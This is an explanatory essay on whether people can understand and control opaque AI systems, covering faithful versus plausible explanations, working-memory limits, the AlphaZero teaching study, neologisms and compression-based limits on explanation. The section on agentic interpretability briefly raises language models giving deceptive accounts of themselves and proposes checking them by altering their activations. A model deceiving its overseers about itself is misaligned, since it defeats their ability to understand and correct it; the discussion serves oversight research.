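# Human comprehension and AI-generated explanations: can people regain control over opaque AI systems?

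## What are an explanation of an AI decision and control over it?

An explanation of an AI decision is information that helps a person understand why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's software refused a loan or why a hospital's software marked a scan as suspicious. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. These explanations are needed because most of today's AI learns from data, and the people who train it don't write the rules it ends up following and can't simply read those rules afterwards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every leading AI company now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing.

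The *target model* is the AI system whose decision somebody wants explained. The *explainer* is the method, or the second AI system, that produces, selects or simplifies the explanation, and the *reader* is the person who receives it. A person can take in only a small part of what determines a large model's output, so an explanation has to be selective. Developers increasingly leave that selection to another AI system that is itself hard to understand. Whether people can regain control this way depends on what we require of an explanation and what we count as control.

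In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defines explaining an act as communicating information that enables an audience to reach a justified understanding of it, rather than just a feeling of understanding. What counts as an explanation depends on the audience's goals and on what it can follow, so a layperson may not understand an account that satisfies an expert.

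### How a trained network reaches a decision

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small ones, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple "activation function" (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). A common activation function replaces every negative sum with zero. The result goes to neurons in the next layer. All these intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*, and the last layer turns them into the decision. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes image-recognition networks in which lower layers represent edges, lines and curves, higher ones represent more complex shapes, and the final step produces a probability for each possible label.

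Developers choose a neural network's architecture, training data and learning procedure, but they do not usually choose the value of any particular weight. The learning procedure starts with initial weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct answers in the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web of connections that "no human can easily decipher".

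The developer does have every weight, but that is not enough. A single neuron might have two inputs with weights of 0.5 and -1.5, no constant, and an activation function that turns negative values into zero. With inputs of 2 and 1, the weighted sum is -0.5, so the output is 0. If the first input rises to 3, the output is still 0, and if it rises to 4, the output becomes 0.5. If the second input had been 0, the step from 2 to 3 would have raised the output from 1 to 1.5. Even in this neuron, there is no single answer to how much the first input matters, because its effect depends on its starting value and on the value of the other input. A large language model has billions of weights. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, considers it almost impossible to understand, predict or systematically intervene on the path from input to output when so many parameters interact, even for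 someone who knows their individual values.

Individual weights may also be the wrong unit to examine, a problem that working through more of the arithmetic would not solve. Many networks learn representations of fairly abstract properties, and Zednik notes that these do not map neatly onto individual parameters. Rabiza makes the same point about neurons, each of which does simple arithmetic but in isolation reveals little about its contribution to the network's behaviour.

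Researchers can train models in which most weights are zero, which makes the remaining connections much easier to trace. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this sparsity reduces the models' capability, and that scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable remains an unsolved challenge.

### Opaque to whom?

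People often call such systems black boxes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the idea of "epistemic opacity" into philosophy through his work on computer simulations. On his 2009 definition, which Zednik adopts, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", so the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step in the computation, and counts it as relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

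The same loan software can therefore be fairly transparent to the engineer who maintains it and opaque to the applicant. People also differ in what they need to know. The engineer needs to know about the internal variables that carry an input through to an output, whereas the applicant needs to know about income and repayment history and would gain nothing from a printout of weights. Read literally, the word "all" would make nearly every machine opaque to nearly everyone. A more usable definition calls a system *opaque* to a person who lacks the knowledge they need to understand its decisions.

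Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes. A process is essentially opaque to a person if their own nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. How strong this condition is depends on what "impossible" means. Zednik reads it practically, as a matter of limited time, money and computing power, in which case better tools can let people know more of those elements. If the limit lies in the human mind itself, an explainer can still offer something useful, but only as a substitute for that knowledge.

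*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) restates Jenna Burrell's widely used 2016 classification of three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, lack of technical training, and the size or complexity of the model. Lazar's example of concealment is COMPAS, a program that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States and whose owner keeps its workings secret as intellectual property. Disclosure would end that secrecy, and teaching or hiring an expert deals with lack of training. Complexity can keep a system opaque even to an expert with full access to it, and it is the only one of the three sources that concerns us here. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that it arises in simulations because they involve more relevant computational steps than a human can follow, and extends the problem to deep neural networks.

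Stein and Raidl go further and suggest that some opacity may be irreducible. They point out that training still surprises designers who have full access to the process. They attribute this to three properties of training: its sensitivity to the initial weights, the feedback in each round of adjustment, and its dependence on the training data. Removing these properties would fundamentally alter how the systems learn. The argument is serious, but it concerns how a network came to have its weights. Why a finished network gave a particular answer is a separate question that is easier to investigate, because researchers can keep the weights fixed and test as many inputs as they like.

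### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model with 100 features. Each feature adds to or subtracts from an applicant's score, and the bank refuses the loan if the score is below zero. This model is far simpler than a neural network because the contributions add up and none affects another. For one applicant, the two largest contributions are -3 for missed payments and -2 for a short time in the current job. The other 98 are small and sum to +4.5. The score is -0.5, so the bank refuses the loan.

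The bank briefly explains that the model refused the application because of missed payments and a short time in the job. The applicant will probably find this explanation convincing, which makes it *plausible* in the terms of *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. This one falls short because it leaves out the +4.5 contribution, although the two contributions it mentions are real and the right size.

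If the applicant stays in the job for another year, the -2 becomes -1. According to the explanation, the score would rise from -5 to -4, which is still a refusal, so applying again seems pointless. But in the full model the new total is -3 - 1 + 4.5 = +0.5, and the bank would approve.

The example shows why ease of reading is a poor test of understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a better test, *forward simulation*, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed. People see an input and the explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the model's decision. An explanation is *comprehensible*, in the sense that matters for control, if its reader can correctly predict what the system would do. The bank's sentence is easy to read and leads to the right prediction for the current application, but to the wrong one for the application a year later.

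One standard way to check faithfulness, erasing features to see whether the decision changes, would not have caught the problem. Erasing the two features that the bank named brings the total to +4.5 and flips the decision, as it should if they mattered. Keeping only those two gives a total of -5, a refusal, which is also as it should be. The explanation passes both checks but still misleads the applicant about the one change they were considering. Researchers rely on proxies like these because they can't directly observe a large model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it. The proxies rest on different assumptions, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

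Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that is unlikely to be found, and they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs. The loan case supports their view. If the bank adds a third number, "everything else: +4.5", the applicant can work out that another year in the job would change the decision, but still can't tell what effect moving house would have.

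An explanation can be plausible but entirely unfaithful. If the bank's letter blamed a low income when income had in fact counted in the applicant's favour, many applicants would believe it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It will tend to produce explanations that people find convincing, with no guarantee that they reflect the target model. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the -3 had come from the hour at which the applicant submitted the form, a faithful explanation would look absurd, but a regulator would very much want to see it.

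Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that people who understood the model well enough to judge more than that would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

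Everything the bank has told the applicant so far is a *local* explanation, an account of one decision. A *global* explanation covers the system's behaviour on all inputs. For this model, it would be the rule that turns each of the 100 features into a contribution, plus the cut-off at zero. Hatherley and colleagues give two common techniques as examples, SHAP for local explanations and partial dependence plots for global ones. SHAP estimates how much each feature moved one prediction away from the average prediction. A partial dependence plot shows how predictions vary with a feature across the whole dataset. Anyone who has the bank's global rule can derive the local explanation for any applicant, but nobody can derive the global rule from one applicant's local explanation. A neighbour with the same missed payments and the same short time in the job may still get a loan because their other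 features contribute +5.5.

### What control consists of

Control over an AI system includes at least four separate abilities: to *predict* what the system will do, to *contest* a decision it has made, to *change* what it does, and to *stop* it. Zednik, drawing on earlier work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, distinguishes six roles around a loan-assessment system. Four kinds of people are enough here: the developer who builds the system, the operator who runs it (the bank, in this example), the affected person, and the regulator.

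The developer, the bank, the regulator and the applicant have different abilities. The developer can change the weights, but often can't predict everything else that will change as a result. The bank can stop using the model at any time without needing an explanation of it. A regulator may be able to order the bank to stop, but contesting the model as discriminatory is easier if the regulator knows whether the model has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. The applicant is in the weakest position. Knowing the complete formula would let them predict their refusal exactly, but would not bring them closer to a loan. They may have *recourse*, a change they can make themselves that would alter the decision, such as the extra year in the job. Recourse changes the outcome for that applicant but does not change the model. They can contest the refusal only if somebody has a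 duty to listen, which depends partly on their legal rights.

Zednik's claim that opacity prevents every one of these people from doing their part seems too strong. In his own examples, a page of documentation would be enough for a bank clerk who does not know in which order to enter a date of birth, or an official who does not know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The regulator looking for discrimination and the engineer who has to remove it have a harder problem, because both need to know what the model has learned.

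Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects and options when they cannot shape yours. The bank has this power over the applicant before it explains its decision, and may well have just as much afterwards. Rabiza expects knowledge of a network's mechanisms to improve prediction and control. That is reasonable for a developer with access to the weights, but for everyone else it depends on further conditions.

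First, the explanation must be faithful. Hatherley and colleagues argue, with some justification, that it can be useful without replicating the model's reasoning exactly, since people confidently rely on human experts whose explanations don't match how they reached their judgments either. But it must be faithful enough for the reader's purpose, and the bank's two-feature letter was not. Second, the reader must understand it well enough to predict what the model would do in the cases they care about. Third, they must be able to act on what they have learned. An applicant with all 100 contributions and a calculator has an explanation that meets the first two conditions, but cannot act on it if the only contribution large enough to matter came from their date of birth.

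## How much of an explanation can a person take in?

The applicant with all 100 contributions needs a calculator because nobody can keep 100 numbers in mind while adding them up. *Working memory*, which holds information while a person is using it, is small. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in it at once. Another psychologist, Nelson Cowan, reviewed the evidence in 2001 and put the limit at about four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

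### Chunks

What counts as one item depends on what the person already knows. Psychologists use the word *chunk* for information that a person has learned to treat as a single item. Lage and colleagues use the letters CIAFBINSA as an example. A reader who knows the American security agencies has three chunks to remember (CIA, FBI and NSA), while a reader who doesn't has nine letters.

Expertise enlarges the chunks but doesn't seem to add room for more of them. In a 1980 experiment, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon had a student practise recalling strings of digits. After more than 230 hours he could repeat 79 digits, up from seven. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he managed about six.

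The same explanation can suit one reader and overwhelm another. A loan officer may see an overdraft, a late card payment and a loan from a relative as signs of one thing, a shortage of cash, while the applicant sees three separate facts. Combining them as "liquidity: -1.5" gives the officer less to take in, but the applicant may have to look up the term. Even the officer can safely rely on the label only if the model treats the three facts the way loan officers do, which is not guaranteed.

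Psychologists call the demand that a task makes on working memory *cognitive load*. Some of it comes from the material and some from the way it is laid out. In pilot studies by Lage and colleagues, people seemed to follow a set of rules more easily as a list than as paragraphs, and moving the blocks of text around the screen changed both speed and accuracy.

Readers also have limited time and energy. Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality* is that people decide with limited knowledge, time and capacity to calculate, so they settle for an option that is good enough. A reader who treats explanations this way will stop at the first one that seems adequate. In the loan example, the reader would stop at the two features the bank named and not read the +4.5 from everything else, even if the bank had printed it.

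### Longer explanations and new concepts

A memory limit of seven items doesn't translate into a limit of seven lines of text, because the explanation stays on the page and the reader doesn't have to memorise it. To learn how long an explanation can be, designers need studies that measure what happens as explanations get longer. Researchers on AI explanations have drawn little on psychology in such work. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences in them.

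In one of the more careful sets of experiments, Lage and colleagues invented aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They also invented a machine learning system that had supposedly learned what each alien liked to eat or which medicine it needed. The explanation was a list of rules, such as that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables when it rains. The researchers wrote the rules by hand in the style of those that learning algorithms produce.

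Participants predicted what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or judged whether changing one of the alien's circumstances would alter the answer. The researchers varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the length of each rule's outcome, the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and how often each condition recurred. A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared repeatedly in the rules. Some explanations named and defined it, while others spelled out the combination each time.

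The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who had passed the practice questions. For correct answers, they estimated these effects on the time people took:

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds per answer, in the two settings |
|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 |
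| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 7.9 to 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 |

A new concept therefore slowed readers about as much as five or six extra rules did. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, that of length in only one (the paper's text and table differ on which), and that of repetition in neither.

Naming the concepts slowed people down. The researchers had predicted that it would save time, because a name makes each rule shorter. They suggest that the definitions may have made the list harder to scan, or that readers had to work through two lines, one to see whether the concept applied and another to use it. Shortening an explanation by introducing a term can make it slower to use, at least for a reader who has only just met the term.

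None of these variations changed accuracy significantly. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper with the same kind of experiment, also reported slower answers and little effect on accuracy. These results don't show that people understand long explanations just as well, because the participants in the 2019 experiments knew that accuracy came first and speed second, and those who couldn't do the task had dropped out at the practice stage. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower. A longer explanation might only slow down an applicant with a free evening, but a doctor with two minutes might misunderstand it. The longest list also had only ten rules, which is much less to take in than a model with 100 features.

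People were also less accurate when they had to judge the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation, and they took significantly longer to do it in five of the six experiments. This is unfortunate because the loan applicant wants to know the effect of a change.

Shorter explanations are not always better, though. The bank's letter, for instance, was short but misleading. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations helped people build an accurate picture of a recommendation system.

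### Seeing the whole model

Some models are simple enough for a bank or an estate agent to show in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use such a model in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a weight and added up the results. One version used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the weights, while for others the model was a black box. In the first experiment, all the versions gave the same rounded prediction for each of the ten ordinary test apartments, so only the presentation differed.

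In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, a task called forward simulation. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights did best. That makes sense, because they only had to add $350,000 for each bathroom, $1,000 for each square foot, and a constant. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

The researchers had not planned this last comparison in advance, but it came out the same way in both experiments. A list of all the weights is about as faithful as an explanation can get, but it was the least comprehensible of the four presentations. The reader has to take in sixteen numbers, eight weights and eight values, and keep a running total. One weight was also confusing in itself, because the model subtracted money for the total number of rooms.

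The experiments also included apartments whose prices the model got badly wrong. It priced one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights had the information they needed to spot this error, yet in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who saw a black box.

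Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model, but it essentially disappeared among participants warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

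The warning supports the idea that the weights kept people from noticing the odd apartment, but "overload" may be too strong a word. Two weights fit into working memory even by Cowan's count, and the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on people's ability to catch these errors. It seems more likely that the weights drew attention away from the apartment. If so, making an explanation short enough to remember does not remove the problem, and a sentence pointing out what is unusual about the case can help more than further details about the model. The participants were laypeople working with one simple model, and estate agents might have noticed the third bathroom without help.

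### The feeling of having understood

Readers are also bad at noticing when they haven't understood an explanation. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, write down step by step how the device worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *AIDE* (2024), a paper on explaining AI with examples, describes it as a form of overconfidence that makes it difficult to judge explanations by asking users whether they understand.

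In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations give people an illusion of understanding. They studied 40 people in supervised sessions and another 107 online, all without technical training. Participants saw SHAP-style explanations of single predictions and had to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less after the researchers examined their understanding.

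Local explanations can lead readers to overestimate how well they understand a model. Each one is easy to follow, so after ten of them a reader may feel they know the model, although they have seen only ten of its decisions.

Ratings of how easy an explanation is to use can be equally misleading. In the alien experiments, these ratings largely followed response times, while accuracy showed no clear trend. Lage and colleagues add that people paid by the task may prefer whatever lets them finish sooner. Forward simulation avoids this problem because it tests readers instead of asking for their ratings. Being tested may also help readers, since Rozenblit and Keil's participants became more realistic about their understanding once they had tried to explain the device.

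### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The runner who remembered 79 digits shows that people can get round the limit by learning new chunks, so perhaps they can also learn the units in which a machine works. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with some of the best chess players in the world.

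AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though the network was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues instead wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

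They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a vector, a list with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find such vectors without human labels, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rated lower. They looked for a vector **v** that satisfied

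**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where **z**⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the preferred line and **z**⁻ₜ for those along the worse one. The concept should be at least as present in the good plan as in the bad plan all the way through. For plans whose point is to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. The procedure favours vectors with few nonzero entries, so that each vector stands for one idea and carries little irrelevant information.

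This produced a large number of candidate concepts, many of them already familiar or relevant to only one position. The researchers then tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they used a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

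The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. First they solved puzzles unaided. Then they studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

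All four grandmasters improved. One went from 0 correct answers out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7, a third from 3 to 5, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters had become better at predicting the system, which is close to forward simulation.

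One of the concepts shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. In a certain position, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. This appeared to waste a move, but the pawn push weakened the opponent's king and made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Every element of the plan was familiar to a strong player, but the combination was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

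The study is weak evidence because it covered only 13 concepts spread over four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and changes that uneven would give a standard error of roughly 0.3 or more. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error.

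A more serious difficulty is that the human part of the study had no comparison group, whereas the researchers compared the computer pupil with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. The final puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided them at random.

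If the gain is real, some people can learn some of a machine's concepts from examples alone. The researchers had trouble describing the concepts they had taught and warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. Their pupils ranked in the top 0.004% of players worldwide and had spent their lives acquiring the chunks on which the lesson built, yet they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. A loan applicant doesn't have the background or the time for this kind of training.

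### New words for machine concepts

Chess players could learn from puzzles without naming what they had learned, but without a name they could hardly have discussed it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words, or neologisms, for concepts that a machine has and people lack, and for human concepts that we want a machine to grasp. A word packs a complicated idea into a unit that people can combine with others. Someone who knows the word "house" can understand "houseboat" without going back to the definition of "house".

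A good word also has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around a table would almost never be used, and a word as general as "thing" conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations go wrong in the same two ways, by listing every operation in the network or by recording only its inputs and outputs.

They also avoid familiar words because these can make a network's concepts seem the same as ours. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that the network has the human notion of sentiment. A new word would remind everyone that the network's notion probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet.

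Hewitt and colleagues grant that ordinary language may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but reply that people can't reason fluently with a paragraph in place of every noun. The limits of working memory support them. In the alien experiments, however, readers were slower with newly named concepts than with the same concepts spelled out. This result may still be compatible with their argument, because the readers had only just learned the names, and Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity would have changed the result. People have to spend time learning a new word before it saves them any, so new words could be more useful to an engineer who works with a model every day than to an applicant who receives one letter from it.

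To show how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They trained only the numbers for the new words, using pairs of better and worse responses, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model therefore behaves exactly as before for anyone who doesn't use the new words.

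Two of the words expressed human concepts to the model. One was for keeping to a requested length. Gemma never met the length requirements in the test instructions without this word, and met them much more often with it. The other was for variety. Without it, Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Random guessing would find it 69% of the time within ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

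Only one word carried information from the machine to people, which is the direction that matters for explanation. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When they asked for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when they asked for one that was extremely *not* "good", it refused to give a recipe. A person can learn from this that Gemma tends to give refusals low marks. But the effect was modest, since "good" responses scored 3.8 out of 5 on average and the opposite scored 3.2.

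Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that neologisms don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful, for example to get the kind of response they want. This tests whether people can change what a system does, and a person could pass the test without being able to predict how the system would behave in any other situation. The researchers also did not test whether people who learned the words understood Gemma any better.

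### A model that teaches its user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models explain themselves as a good teacher would, starting from what the user already knows. During a conversation, the model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and use this to decide what to explain next. It would also offer clarifications that the user didn't think to request. The user would gradually come to understand the model better.

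This could make better use of people's limited working memory. If the applicant mentions that they plan to stay in their job for another year, the system can leave out most of the 100 features and explain what the extra year would change. Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks just beyond what they can manage alone. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that finds the right difficulty for each chess player, designs puzzles to match and answers questions. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study couldn't try their own move and see how AlphaZero would have replied, but the researchers suggest adding this in future work.

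Kim and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and they acknowledge several weaknesses in their idea. A conversation is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation and may miss important behaviour. It also depends on the model's cooperation. Writing in mid-2025, they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted to use conversation while that remained true. Where a model might be deceptive and the stakes are high, they recommend examining its internals instead. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, to make it harder for the model to keep false statements about itself consistent.

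It would also be hard to test whether such teaching works. What the user says is part of the method, so the conversation will differ between users and may differ for the same user on different days. A central criticism in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) is that other researchers will struggle to reproduce an explanation that depends on the path of the conversation, or to isolate what made the difference. The paper adds that a fluent explanation need not be faithful, and that a model describing its own limitations may introduce new errors.

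Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human users in some tests, but insist that results on real tasks, such as whether engineers debug a model faster, remain critical. A simulated user can't show whether an explanation would overload a person's working memory, so human trials matter more here than for most methods.

Unlike a list of weights or a set of rules, a conversation also leaves nothing that other people can inspect. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which the user can check and correct. An applicant could take it to a lawyer or a regulator. But it would have to be short enough for them to read, and the model would again choose what to leave out.

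## Must a short explanation of a complex system leave something out?

A lawyer may only have time to read a short summary, but a good enough one might fit everything that matters on one page. Several researchers have tried to prove that this is impossible for a sufficiently complex system. Most of their proofs treat an explanation as a compressed description of the system and use the mathematics of compression to calculate how short it can be.

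### Yampolskiy's two claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made two claims about advanced AI in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Unexplainability* means that nobody can explain some of a system's decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation. The two claims are nearly the same as worded here, but he bases the first on the size of the system and the second on the limits of what a reader can understand.

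A large network's decision may depend on billions of factors. An exact report of them would be a copy of the network, which is no use to a reader, while a simplified report leaves out factors that contributed. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a mortgage model much like the bank's model with 100 features. To show that the problem can't be avoided, he compares explaining with lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can restore the original exactly. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. One very long number can encode a decision together with the model and data behind it. Some numbers can't be compressed, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions can't be explained.

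The only proven step in this argument is that no method can shorten every file. Yampolskiy asserts without proof that explaining a decision amounts to compressing the model and data behind it. A compressed file must preserve everything, but by his own account an explanation needs only what is relevant to the decision. If a language model refuses someone a loan, what it has learned about chess is probably irrelevant. He also doesn't show that any real system's decisions are incompressible. He objects that an AI limited to decisions it can explain would not make the best decisions, but this assumes that the best decisions are the incompressible ones, which is the point in dispute.

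His case for incomprehensibility relies mostly on analogy. He compares people listening to a superintelligent AI to a small child who asks where babies come from and gets either a very simplified answer or one about storks. He also suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has scored that high. Some of the results he cites are theorems, for example that simple abstract machines can't recognise certain languages that more powerful machines can, but applying them to people, who have pen, paper and computers, is again an analogy.

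Yampolskiy also uses "explanation" in a different sense here. He writes that an explanation should ideally prove that the decision was correct, as when a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Such a proof is valid even if the program chose the move for some other reason, so it doesn't need to be faithful. Proofs can be too long for anyone to check, but he gives no example of an AI decision for which every proof is too long.

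### Counting explanations

A small example shows why the proven step holds. Suppose a bank asks each applicant two yes/no questions. The bank's rule must approve or refuse each of the four possible combinations of answers, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. If an explanation can be at most two bits (0s or 1s) long, there are only seven possible explanations: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. An exact explanation has to identify a single rule, so at least nine of the 16 rules have no exact explanation that short.

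With ten yes/no questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. If explanations can be up to 500 bits long, about as much as a sentence of 70 characters, the number of explanations is

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰¹ − 1.

A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer in each of 1,024 cases can be written out in full as a table of 1,024 bits. Fewer than one such rule in 2⁵²³, a number with 158 digits, has an exact explanation of 500 bits or less. Even with a limit of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in eight million does. For almost every rule, the shortest exact explanation is about as long as the full table. This holds for any language people might use for the explanations, including one that an AI invents for the purpose.

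Explanations that are sometimes wrong can be shorter. Roughly 500 bits are enough to list the answers for 500 of the 1,024 cases. Answering "yes" to all the others will be right about half the time, so about three quarters of all the answers will be correct. The computer scientist Shrisha Rao (2025) claims in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that for a randomly chosen rule, nearly every explanation shorter than the full table is wrong in at least a quarter of the cases. This can't be right, because an explanation that lists three quarters of the answers and guesses the rest is wrong in only about an eighth of the cases. His proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, so almost no random rule has a very short explanation that is even roughly right.

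### Are trained models like random rules?

The counting argument applies to rules picked at random from all possible rules, but developers don't pick models that way. With a random rule, the answer in one case doesn't help predict the answer in any other, so a learning procedure could do no better than guessing on cases outside its training data. A model that predicts well for new applicants must have learned some pattern.

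The size of a model also limits which rules it can represent. A model that adds up ten contributions and a constant, each taking 16 bits, takes 176 bits, so it can represent at most 2¹⁷⁶ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. Large networks are limited in the same way. The weights of a language model with seven billion weights of eight bits each take 56 billion bits, which is less than 2³⁶. If the model answers yes/no questions of 1,000 bits, or about 140 characters, the table for a random rule on such questions would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits, so the network is far simpler than a random rule.

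The model is still far too complicated for a person to read. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) calculate that someone reading day and night at 238 words per minute would get through about four billion bits in a year. At that rate, reading the model's weights would take 14 years.

The weights only set an upper limit on how long an exact description has to be. A network with a billion weights that refuses every application can be explained exactly in three words: "it always refuses". The shortest description of a particular trained model lies somewhere between three words and 56 billion bits, and we can't work out where by counting. There is some evidence that real networks are simpler than we would expect from their size.

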